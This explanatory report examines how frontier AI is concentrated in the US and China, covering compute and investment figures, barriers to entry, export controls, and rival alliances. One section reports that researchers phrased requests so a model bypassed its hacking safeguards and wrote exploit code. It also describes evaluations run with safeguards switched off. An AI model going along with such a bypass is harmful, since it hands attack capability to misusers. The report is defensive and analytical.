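# The US–China duopoly in frontier AI: concentration of power, diversity of approaches, and possible counterweights

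## What does it mean to call frontier AI a US–China duopoly?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. The best-known American developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini). Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the e-commerce group Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither company matches the leaders. In *The AI Divide*, a Foreign Affairs article, Winter-Levy and Leicht (2026) saw no sign of the gap narrowing.

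In economics, a duopoly is a market with two sellers. Here the word means, more loosely, that two countries host almost all the sellers, with several competing in each country. The term also somewhat overstates China's position. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) put DeepSeek roughly half a year behind the best models in July 2025, and the best Chinese models still trail by some months, so a strict enough definition of "frontier" would include only the United States.

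### How developers make a frontier model

The main ingredients are data and compute, a term for both the specialised chips and data centres and the amount of calculation they supply. A developer starts with a neural network, in effect an enormous formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During pre-training, the network predicts each next word or word fragment in text from web pages, books and computer code. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct continuations more likely.

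By a common rule of thumb, this stage takes six arithmetic operations per parameter for each word fragment in the data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of data needs 6 × 10²⁴ operations, which would take one leading chip of 2023 several centuries. Developers therefore run many thousands of chips at once, and the largest recent models took far more computation than this example.

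Pre-training produces a model that continues text, and post-training turns it into an assistant. People write example answers or choose the better of two, and the developer trains the model to give answers like the ones they wrote or chose. Where a computer can check the result, as in mathematics and programming, the model can also learn by trial and error. Much of what people mean by a model's "values" comes from post-training, such as what it refuses to do, how it handles religion or politics, and whose manners it treats as normal. It therefore matters who rates the answers and who writes the raters' instructions.

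AI models need compute to produce every answer, as well as for training. A ministry that uses an American model over the internet therefore depends constantly on an American company's data centre. Winter-Levy and Leicht contrast this with weapons and energy, which a country can stockpile.

Open-weight models are the main way around that dependence. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can download, run and modify the model. Chinese companies are now the main publishers of such models. *Sovereignty by Download*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives the example of AfriqueQwen-14B, which researchers in Montreal made by continuing the pre-training of a version of Qwen on 20 African languages. In distillation, a different shortcut, a developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. This transfers much of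 the stronger model's skill at a fraction of the cost, and probably some of its habits of judgement.

Governments intervene mostly through export controls, which require companies to get a licence before supplying a technology to foreign countries or persons. The Biden administration sorted countries into three tiers with different access to advanced American chips. India, Singapore and Malaysia would have faced caps, according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025). The Trump administration then withdrew the scheme.

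Chips are one layer of the AI stack, which runs from minerals and energy through chips and data centres to models and applications. Neither country controls all of it. American firms design the leading chips, but a Taiwanese company manufactures most of them, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can supply. American officials nonetheless talk about the stack as a single thing to be won. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* quotes David Sacks, speaking as White House AI czar, defining victory as 80 percent of the world using the American stack.

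Winter-Levy and Leicht use "middle powers" for states such as France, India and the United Kingdom, which have capable governments and real economic resources but lack the scale, capital, energy and compute to build frontier systems alone. AI Frontiers offers the G20 minus the United States and China as a rough shorthand. This leaves out Taiwan and counts the Netherlands only as part of the European Union, though both are very important to the supply of chips. Most countries are not middle powers by either definition and have less to bargain with.

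### Countries and firms

People who worry about concentration often switch between talking about states and talking about companies without noticing. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* describes the AI world as "currently bipolar", which is a claim about states. It also observes that the leading companies hold most of the ability to build new models and most of the knowledge of their weaknesses, which makes those companies geopolitical actors in their own right. The worry in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* is the US market, where a few very large companies command most of the investment.

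Concentration among companies and concentration among countries call for different tests. If a Brazilian bank dislikes OpenAI's prices, it can go to Anthropic or Google, so the rivalry between American firms protects it. If the US government forbids the sale of frontier AI to Brazil, the bank loses access to all three companies at once. A new frontier developer in Texas would help the bank in the first case but not the second.

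*The Great AI Divide* (Chandran, 2026) records a June 2026 panel in New York where Sam Winter-Levy named three recent trends that could limit other countries' access to frontier AI. American developers have begun to choose who gets their strongest models, as Anthropic did at first with Mythos. Demand for compute has outgrown supply, so companies ration it. And the US and Chinese governments have become more assertive about who may use the technology. More competition between firms could ease the first two constraints, but it would do little to stop a government from blocking access.

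### What the critics object to

Winter-Levy and Leicht are chiefly concerned with power. They warn that much of the world could end up in "technological vassalage", and they give three reasons. Access to the best models depends on decisions in Washington and Beijing. Job losses, cybercrime and other harms will reach the middle powers whether or not they share in the benefits. And these countries have little leverage over how the technology develops. The gap might persist, they argue, because more compute produces better models, which bring in users and revenue that pay for more compute. They concede that a cut-off would do limited damage today, because few hospitals, power grids or armed forces need frontier AI to function. Their argument is therefore mostly a forecast, and its strength depends on how quickly essential services adopt these systems.

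The historian Niall Ferguson, Lisa Klaassen of the Oxford Internet Institute and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt go further and describe two AI "empires" in an article of October 2026, which Huxiu carries in Chinese as *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026). They argue that the two countries do not need to coerce anyone or even build alliances, because every state that wants advanced AI comes to depend on them.

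In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, an essay for TIME, Aditya Vashistha (2026), who leads the Cornell Global AI Initiative, also criticises whose needs and values AI reflects, arguing that the rest of the world has little say in how others build, test and govern it. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) summarises his argument that AI is entering schools, hospitals and government offices worldwide, while people elsewhere decide its safety standards, the values it reflects and the languages it supports. His evidence includes an estimate that the two countries received 82 percent of new AI computing capacity between 2022 and mid-2026, and a finding that three quarters of the researchers in a study of a leading AI conference worked for American or Chinese employers.

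At the June panel, Vashistha said that developers design AI by and for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which hold about 15 percent of the world's people. When asked what a Muslim man looks like, early versions of ChatGPT gave every man the same headscarf and white beard. Vashistha said such biases have since eased but remain deeply rooted. One cause is that post-training uses data sets recording which answers people prefer, and many of these do not exist for most countries of the Global South. Vashistha also pointed out that many safety tests ignore prejudice against disabled people, who number about a billion.

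These are serious points, but they only partly apply to a US–China duopoly. China is neither Western nor democratic, so extending an argument about Western bias to Chinese models requires separate evidence. A disabled American already lives in one of the two dominant countries, so a new frontier company in Paris or Delhi would not obviously serve that person better than the existing companies do.

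### Four claims that can come apart

The complaint as a whole contains at least four claims:

1. Companies in two countries carry out nearly all frontier development.
2. This gives those countries power over everyone else.
3. It narrows the technical approaches, values and perspectives that shape AI.
4. Particular counterweights, such as public funding for independent developers or a joint multinational project, would help at an acceptable cost and risk.

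One can accept that AI development is concentrated without accepting the conclusions drawn from it. Power over other countries depends heavily on the frontier premium, the gap in usefulness between the best models and cheap or open alternatives. Winter-Levy acknowledged at the panel that nobody yet knows how large this gap will be. In cybersecurity, parts of finance and scientific research, a country with a merely decent model might lose badly to one with the best. But if open models slightly behind the frontier do most jobs well enough, the outlook for middle powers is much less bleak, because no one can take away the models these countries have already downloaded.

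Concentrated power can also exist without narrowness, and vice versa. A single company could train its model in two hundred languages, hire raters on every continent, and still have the power to switch the service off. Conversely, twenty countries could each fund a national developer, but if they all trained on much the same English-heavy web and distilled the same leading American model, variety might hardly change. Two countries also don't necessarily take the same approach. The Union of Concerned Scientists finds Chinese companies much more interested in robotics and other AI with immediate industrial uses.

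The claim about remedies needs its own evidence even if all the earlier claims are true, because a measure that addresses one complaint may not address another. Running an American model in a data centre in Germany gives Germany more control over its data and perhaps some protection against a sudden cut-off, though the model will become outdated quickly without updates from its maker. It doesn't change the model's values. Giving OpenAI a good collection of Yoruba speakers' preferences for post-training might improve the model's behaviour for those speakers, but Nigeria would be as dependent as before.

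### The case for two

The opposing view is that two countries developing frontier AI may be enough, partly because they compete for users abroad. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the US Senate in May 2025 that the race would be won by the country whose technology the rest of the world adopts most broadly, and a seller who believes this has reason to offer good terms. That spring, according to Chatham House, Microsoft promised European data centres under European law, OpenAI offered to help countries build their own infrastructure, and the US administration prepared to relax its limits on chip exports. Malaysia courts investment from both sides. AI Frontiers suggests that if both powers treated AI mainly as something to sell, access could spread fairly evenly, and that this might be the most stable outcome.

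All of this requires that customers can switch. If each supplier had a captive bloc, the market would be closer to two monopolies. Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) describes two rival groupings, the American-led Pax Silica, which aims to secure supply chains, and a Chinese-led organisation that 29 countries joined in founding in July 2026. Neither is yet a settled bloc, but Washington has reportedly told the signatories of one of its AI declarations that they cannot belong to both camps.

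The other part of the case is about agreement. If every pair of countries developing frontier AI has to trust and monitor each other, two countries need one such relationship and six need fifteen. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Experts criticized the summit for bringing no breakthrough (The News International, *US, China agree on AI ‘communication channel’ after Trump-Xi summit*, 2026), and the channel does not limit what either side may build. In *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026), Singer thinks the two can cooperate without trust, but that they do not yet agree on which risks are the most serious. Ferguson, Klaassen and Schmidt see promise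 in restricting the most dangerous models but expect compliance to be hard to monitor.

Having few parties probably makes a bargain easier to strike, and it makes collusion easier for the same reason. A pact between the US and China to withhold the most dangerous capabilities might be what safety requires, but other countries, such as Indonesia, could find it hard to distinguish from a pact to reserve the best models for those two countries.

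## How concentrated is frontier AI development, and what keeps others out?

### Compute, money and models

Compute is the easiest input to count, and most of the figures people quote come from the research institute Epoch AI. It added up the performance of the world's AI chip clusters by the country where they are located, and found that in May 2025 the United States had about three quarters of the total and China had 15 percent. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects that the Washington think tank CNAS launched in April 2026, gives 90 percent for the two countries together. According to its footnote, that number is also based on Epoch AI's figures from May 2025, so it is not a separate measurement.

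A later estimate in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based on customs records and domestic production data, is that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. The drop in China's share from 15 to 10 percent may not be a real decline, because the method changed.

China's share is smaller still when measured by chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Chinese companies at just over 5 percent at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud firms. That estimate excludes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad and chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (the leading chip of 2023) by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total computing power.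 The range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Private investment in AI in 2025 was about $286 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to one. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), which takes these numbers from Stanford University, adds that the Chinese figure excludes much state-directed funding. Capital spending by large technology companies is probably a better guide to who is building. The consultancy BCG counts more than $400 billion in the United States in 2025 and $63 billion in China, or about six to one. The number of data centres is best ignored as a measure because it counts small and large facilities equally. The United States has 5,427 and China 449, which puts China behind Germany as well.

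The usual source for counts of finished models is a list that Epoch AI curates by hand. It includes models that advanced the state of the art, have historical importance or drew many citations, so a "notable" model need not be a frontier model. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses this list to count 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Brookings reports that South Korea's science ministry has since given counts of 59 for the United States, 35 for China and eight for South Korea. The counts are probably higher because Epoch AI kept adding models after Stanford copied the list in February 2026.

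These additions make comparisons between years unreliable. In the revised data that Stanford used, the number of new models fell in every major region, including China. Yet the Council on Foreign Relations gives a figure of 15 notable Chinese models for 2024, and comparing that with the 30 for 2025 would suggest that Chinese output doubled.

### One number for concentration

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, the sum of the squared percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, two equal participants score 5,000, and ten score 1,000. The 2023 US merger guidelines treat markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized participants that would produce it.

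In May 2025, the United States held 75 percent of compute and China held 15 percent. Together they contribute 75² + 15² = 5,850 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures concentration by summing squared shares. The remaining 10 percent would add only 100 points even if one country held all of it.

The largest owners of AI compute are the five American "hyperscalers", which operate the biggest data centres. Together they hold 71 percent of the world's total. Google has about 25 percent, and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle hold the other 46 percent. If those four split it evenly, the sum of squared shares is 25² + 4 × 11.5² = 1,154, and the many smaller owners bring it to roughly 1,200.

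| What is counted | Largest shares (%) | Index | Equal-sized equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute by country, May 2025 | 75, 15 | about 5,900 | 1.7 |
| Compute by country, since 2022 | 72, 10 | 5,300 to 5,600 | 1.8 to 1.9 |
| Notable models by country, 2025 | 56, 34, 6 | about 4,300 | 2.3 |
| Compute by owning company, end of 2025 | 25, then four at about 11.5 | about 1,200 | 8 |
| Notable models by organisation, 2025 | 21, 13, 12, 8 | about 1,000 | 10 |

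Calculating the index by company instead of by country cuts it by more than three quarters. OpenAI released 19 of the notable models in 2025, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic seven, and many other companies released fewer. Those shares would not alarm a competition authority. But a foreign government worried about being cut off cares about the country figures, where the concentration is extreme.

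The company rows also make the industry look more competitive than it is. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use, so the ownership figures credit those chips to the companies that rent them out. Anthropic rents mainly from Google and Amazon, and Google is also one of its main competitors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates what developers actually used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents: 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, about a million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. As a separate market, these five score about 2,200. The estimates are uncertain (Google DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million), and adding the Chinese developers would lower the score. Ownership is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers'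 share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025.

### One leader and a fast follower

The country index for compute is 5,900, above the 5,000 that two equal shares would give, because one country's share is five times the other's. Capability is even more concentrated. Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single scale, and every model that held the top position from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. If "frontier" means only the best model available, the country index is 10,000, the maximum, because one country holds the entire share.

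Government testers have reached similar results. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 in five fields, partly with questions that no developer had seen, and placed it about eight months behind the leading American models. It later judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu (Z.ai), to be about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 of December 2025, then about six months old. As a US agency, CAISI has a stake in the result, but the British AI Security Institute found much the same on hacking tasks. According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, the institute found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models four to seven months older. Through most of 2025, the best open models had been six to ten months behind.

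By the summer of 2026, China appeared to be catching up. ChinaTechNews's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the performance gap had shrunk to 6 percent in June, from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3 percent. But Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) describes the December ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google filled the top ten places. The best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47 points, 18 fewer than Claude Fable 5.2, compared with a gap of four points in January.

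Part of that jump comes from a change in the test. Artificial Analysis now gives 60 percent of the weight to unpublished questions, which developers cannot train for, and 55 percent to complex, multi-step tasks. But Huxiu also reports that the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven and the best Chinese score by one. Older tests can understate the gap, because two models that both answer nearly every question correctly will get almost equal scores even if their abilities differ widely.

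The difference seems to be largest on long and difficult work. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes a joint British and American trial of Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. In a test of breaking into browser software, the best closed models gained full control in about 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 did so in none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not get that performance from them.

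The lag in months and the gap in points may also change at different rates. If American developers improve their models faster than before, a Chinese developer that stays exactly seven months behind will fall further behind in capability.

BCG describes China's approach to frontier models as that of a "fast follower", which fits the evidence better than the idea of two equal leaders. China's pace depends on access to foreign chips and on learning from American models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, expects a lag of up to nine months as export controls and a crackdown on distillation take effect. "Duopoly" is still a fair term, mainly because no other country is close. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) examined the government-backed models that other countries have trained from scratch and found all of them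 far behind the frontier. Two thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3.

### Barriers to entry

The first barrier is rising cost. Woodward and Rogoyski, drawing on a 2024 study by Ben Cottier and colleagues, write that the cost of frontier AI development multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At that rate, it would be 8 to 43 times higher after three years. A government that budgeted enough to match today's leaders but took three years to start would have only between 1/8 and 1/43 of the money it needed.

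The final training run is only part of the cost of developing a frontier model. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went to experiments, which a newcomer must also pay for unless it can copy the results. OpenAI's total computing power grew about 17-fold in the two years to the end of 2025.

Some of this spending may be unnecessary. Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, scored 145 on Epoch AI's capability scale, while Grok 4, released that July, scored 147. Epoch AI estimates, speculatively by its own account, that training Grok 4 took over a hundred times as much computation. Following the leader costs much less than leading, at least for a developer that can learn from the leader's published work and outputs. Claims that a model built on a small budget fully matches the leaders are more doubtful. Stanford HAI describes Olmo 3.1 Think, a small American research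 model, as comparable to Grok 4 on several tests despite having almost 90 times fewer parameters. But on the one test it charts, a school mathematics competition, Olmo 3 scored 78 percent and Grok 4 scored 93.

More funding cannot immediately increase the supply of chips, either. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes virtually every leading AI chip, and two Korean companies and one American company lead in the special memory these chips require. CNAS (2026) says chip production is limiting the growth of AI compute in 2026, since new factories take years to build. Export controls further restrict China's supply. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory.

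The chips also need electricity. At the end of 2025 the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 gigawatts, close to New York State's peak demand, and OpenAI accounted for 1.9 gigawatts of that. Power constrains the leaders too. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on data centres in 2026, roughly 2 percent of US GDP, and warns that grid capacity, permitting rules and political opposition are becoming tighter constraints. A country with spare power could attract some of that construction, but hosting data centres would still leave it far from having a frontier developer.

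Skilled people are less concentrated than chips and can move. China trains nearly half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, while the United States attracts the most talented. That attraction may be weakening. Stanford HAI finds that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017, and by 80 percent in the last year alone. Switzerland and Singapore have the most AI researchers and developers relative to population, but neither has a frontier developer, which suggests that talent is not enough without compute.

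The last barrier is revenue, which pays for the next model's compute and so completes the cycle that Winter-Levy and Leicht describe. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Z.ai took in $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, while OpenAI has committed more than 450 times that amount, about $50 billion, to compute for 2026. Low prices used to help Chinese companies win customers, and in May 2026 the best Chinese model cost less than a sixth as much per word fragment as the best American one. By December, Huxiu reports, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost about $5 per completed task on the Artificial Analysis tests, while OpenAI's stronger GPT-6.2 Sol cost about $1. The two comparisons use different units, and a model with a lower price per word fragment can still cost more per task if it needs many more fragments to finish.

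This cycle could weaken. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the industry borrows far more than it earns, so funding for the next model depends largely on investors' belief in future revenue. Chip supply may also become a limit. Epoch AI estimates that the top developers still use less than half of the world's AI compute, which has let OpenAI and Anthropic increase their compute faster than the total supply has grown. Once the top developers use most of that supply, they can grow only as fast as factories make new chips, and followers might then find it easier to keep up.

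### Where the field is wider

AI research papers appear to be much less concentrated by country than compute. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) divides the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions and adds up the shares by country. Mainland China's share rose from under 5 percent in 2000 to nearly 36 percent in 2025. The combined share of the United States and the European Union fell from over 57 percent to less than 25 percent, and India's rose substantially. China's share alone adds about 1,300 points to the concentration index. No other country comes near that share, so the total is probably below 2,000, a third of the figure for compute. Only about half of the papers record where their authors work, which leaves a large gap in the data.

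China also leads in influential papers, producing 41 of the 100 most cited in 2024, up from 33 in 2021. But publishing papers is not enough to produce frontier models, or China would be ahead and India would be a serious contender. Companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, while universities by themselves produced one, and developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95. Hung suggests that some American research has moved into company laboratories that publish less. The wide spread of papers means that many countries understand the basic science, but the practical knowledge of how to build the best models stays inside a few firms.

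Newcomers still appear, mostly in China. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American developers with a changing group of dozens of Chinese ones, and notes that hardly anyone had heard of DeepSeek before early 2025. Open weights help newcomers because one company can build on another's published model. A Korean or French company can download the same models, but it lacks the large home market and state investment that Chinese companies have.

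South Korea has come closer than any other country to joining the US and China at the frontier. It produced five to eight notable models in 2025 and, with government backing, four more in the first half of 2026. SK Telecom trained one of the country's larger models, A.X K1, on about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments). The model has 519 billion parameters and uses 33 billion of them to process each token. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is about half of what Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking and 1/250 of the estimate for Grok 4.

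## What power does the duopoly give the two countries over everyone else?

Having most of the world's AI chips gives a country power only if its government can use them to change what others do. Woodward and Rogoyski apply a theory by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman to AI. In this theory, a country at the centre of a network can influence others by shutting them out (the "chokepoint effect") or by watching what passes through the network (the "panopticon effect"). Washington can cut off models, license chips, control cloud services, set default rules, and make access conditional on political alignment. Beijing has weaker versions of most of these tools.

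### Cutting off models

The clearest case so far began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Amazon researchers then found a way to phrase requests so that Fable 5 would identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Their report alarmed the Trump administration, according to CyberScoop.

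On 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which can impose a licence requirement on one company without a general rule. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before supplying either model to any foreign person anywhere, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

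In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said the process should be transparent and set out in law.

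That month OpenAI also limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners and shared their names with the government. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that it did so at the government's request. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil, 2026) says the government "barred" a public release. The difference between a request and a ban may have meant little, since the same government shut down a competitor's product that month.

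On 26 June the Commerce Department let selected American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the letter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 percent of cases. It also promised the government early access to its most capable new models, computing power for tests, and prompt notice of serious misuse. Bove (2026) called the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

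The case shows that the US government can cut off the whole world, including allies, from a frontier model within hours and without published criteria. Woodward and Rogoyski report that foreigners' remote use of American software had not generally counted as an export, and that officials had never enforced export controls against access to a running model. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

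The outage is much weaker evidence that Washington will use models to coerce particular countries. The administration demanded nothing from any foreign government, and American customers lost the models too. The outage was also too short, and the substitutes too good, to show how a long one would affect a bank or a hospital. But a cut-off aimed at one country would be easier to carry out than this one, because a company can block most customers there by billing address and network location instead of checking every user's citizenship.

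The cut-off may also have done little to contain the capability that worried officials. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's test, every model it tried could produce the same exploit, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but other developers were also offering alternatives. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the directive and advertised it as a model that any business could download and run itself. Rio de Janeiro's city government published its own model, built on Qwen, a day later. Such models take longer than a few days to train, so the directive mainly changed how they were marketed. It may still have changed some customers' choices. Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department official, predicts in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) that much of the world will lean, at least marginally, towards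 Chinese open-weight models.

Satellite navigation offers a precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and afterwards it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that this possibility alone led Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, to spend tens of billions of dollars on their own systems. Frontier AI would be harder to duplicate because a frontier model is out of date within months, while a navigation system stays useful for many years.

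China could also cut off access to its models. Reuters reported, in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post, that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to some leading Chinese models. Beijing could stop companies from publishing new weights or serving foreign customers online, though models already downloaded would stay in use.

### Licensing chips

Chip controls work more slowly than cutting off access to models. A country that can no longer buy advanced chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind as better ones appear elsewhere. But chip controls have a broader effect, because they also determine which countries could ever train a frontier model.

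The United States tightened its controls on chips and chipmaking machines for China in October 2022, and later extended them to countries through which it thought chips might reach China. The Biden administration's three-tier scheme of January 2025 would also have controlled the weights of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and given eighteen close allies preferential access. The Trump administration withdrew the scheme that May but kept the underlying legal powers, which it used against Anthropic a year later.

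A threshold based on training computation can miss capable models. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2 Thinking, which nearly matched Grok 4, took only about one twenty-fifth of the computation needed to reach the threshold.

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues more broadly against relying on chips, because developers learn to do more with less hardware, enforcement has gaps, and the grey market is growing faster than the agencies meant to contain it. The scale of smuggling into China supports this argument, but it also implies that the controls make chips scarce enough to be worth smuggling.

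The United States cannot run this system alone, because it relies on Taiwanese and Dutch suppliers and needs partners for enforcement. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the United States and nine other countries, including India, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, signed a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive AI technology. China can also retaliate further up the supply chain, where it has near-monopolies over several critical minerals. It restricted their supply during the tariff war that began in 2025.

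### Controlling cloud services

Countries and companies that cannot buy chips can rent them, as Chinese developers do abroad. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so a US government that could direct them would have a large say in who can rent it. Chatham House recommends more control over rented compute, including limits on access to inference (running a trained model to produce answers).

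The June directive also cut off customers who bought Fable 5 through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Using a data centre in Frankfurt or Mumbai would not have preserved their access if it depended on an American company for the model.

Cloud services also come closest to Farrell and Newman's panopticon. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to detect attacks, and it has promised to tell US officials about significant patterns of misuse. The data could also reveal what foreign companies and ministries are working on, and a government with the right legal order might obtain it.

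This kind of control depends on knowing who the customer is. Anthropic could not establish its users' nationality, and a company renting out chips might find it just as hard to tell who a foreign intermediary is acting for. A country can also avoid this control by running open-weight models on its own hardware.

### Setting default rules and content

Foreign users are also subject to rules they had no part in making. Anthropic's new filter, which it introduced worldwide, flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming. A programmer in Nairobi got a more restrictive product because of a negotiation between an American company and the US government. Decisions made during post-training also affect users worldwide.

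The two governments also promote different rules for AI. In June 2026, nearly three dozen countries signed an American declaration that committed them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). In July, China submitted a doctrine of "digital sovereignty" to the United Nations, according to Stanciuc's *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

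This influence is broad, but a government would struggle to use it to win a particular concession, because customers can switch to a model with other defaults, and anyone with the weights can retrain a model to behave differently. Defaults matter most where people never notice them or lack the money and skill to change them.

### Access in exchange for alignment

The American-led Pax Silica began in December 2025 with seven countries: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), 25 signatories had joined, and 35 countries had signed the separate AI Opportunity Statement. The EU signed the Pax Silica declaration in June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

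The *Pax Silica Declaration* commits its signatories to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" across the whole AI stack. It does not guarantee access, define a trusted partner or forbid membership of other groups. It offered little protection against the June directive. The United Kingdom, Japan and the other founders had been members for half a year, and they lost access to Fable 5 along with everyone else.

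China's alternative, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, is a formal intergovernmental body based in Shanghai. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), 29 founding members signed the agreement on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan. By 19 August it had 38 members. Xi Jinping used the launch to promote China's open-weight models as a challenge to American influence.

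The United States then prepared to make countries choose between Pax Silica and competing initiatives. Reuters saw an undated draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. In it, the department wrote that a country could not combine Pax Silica with membership in "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". Reuters could not establish when officials would send the letter or whether they would revise it first. By October the department was saying publicly that trusted partners could not be "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, according to *'Everyone is hedging'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. The word "substantively" leaves room for a country to join a competing initiative as well, if it does little there.

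Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both the American and Chinese AI initiatives. Its AI minister joined Pax Silica in Washington in June and signed China's agreement in Shanghai three weeks later. RUSI's *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives* says the country needs technology from both powers and wants a say in the rules. The policy seems to have benefited Kazakhstan so far. The country has signed a deal worth up to $10 billion, involving Nvidia, for a "data center valley", and officials there say Chinese direct investment reached a record $2.8 billion in 2025.

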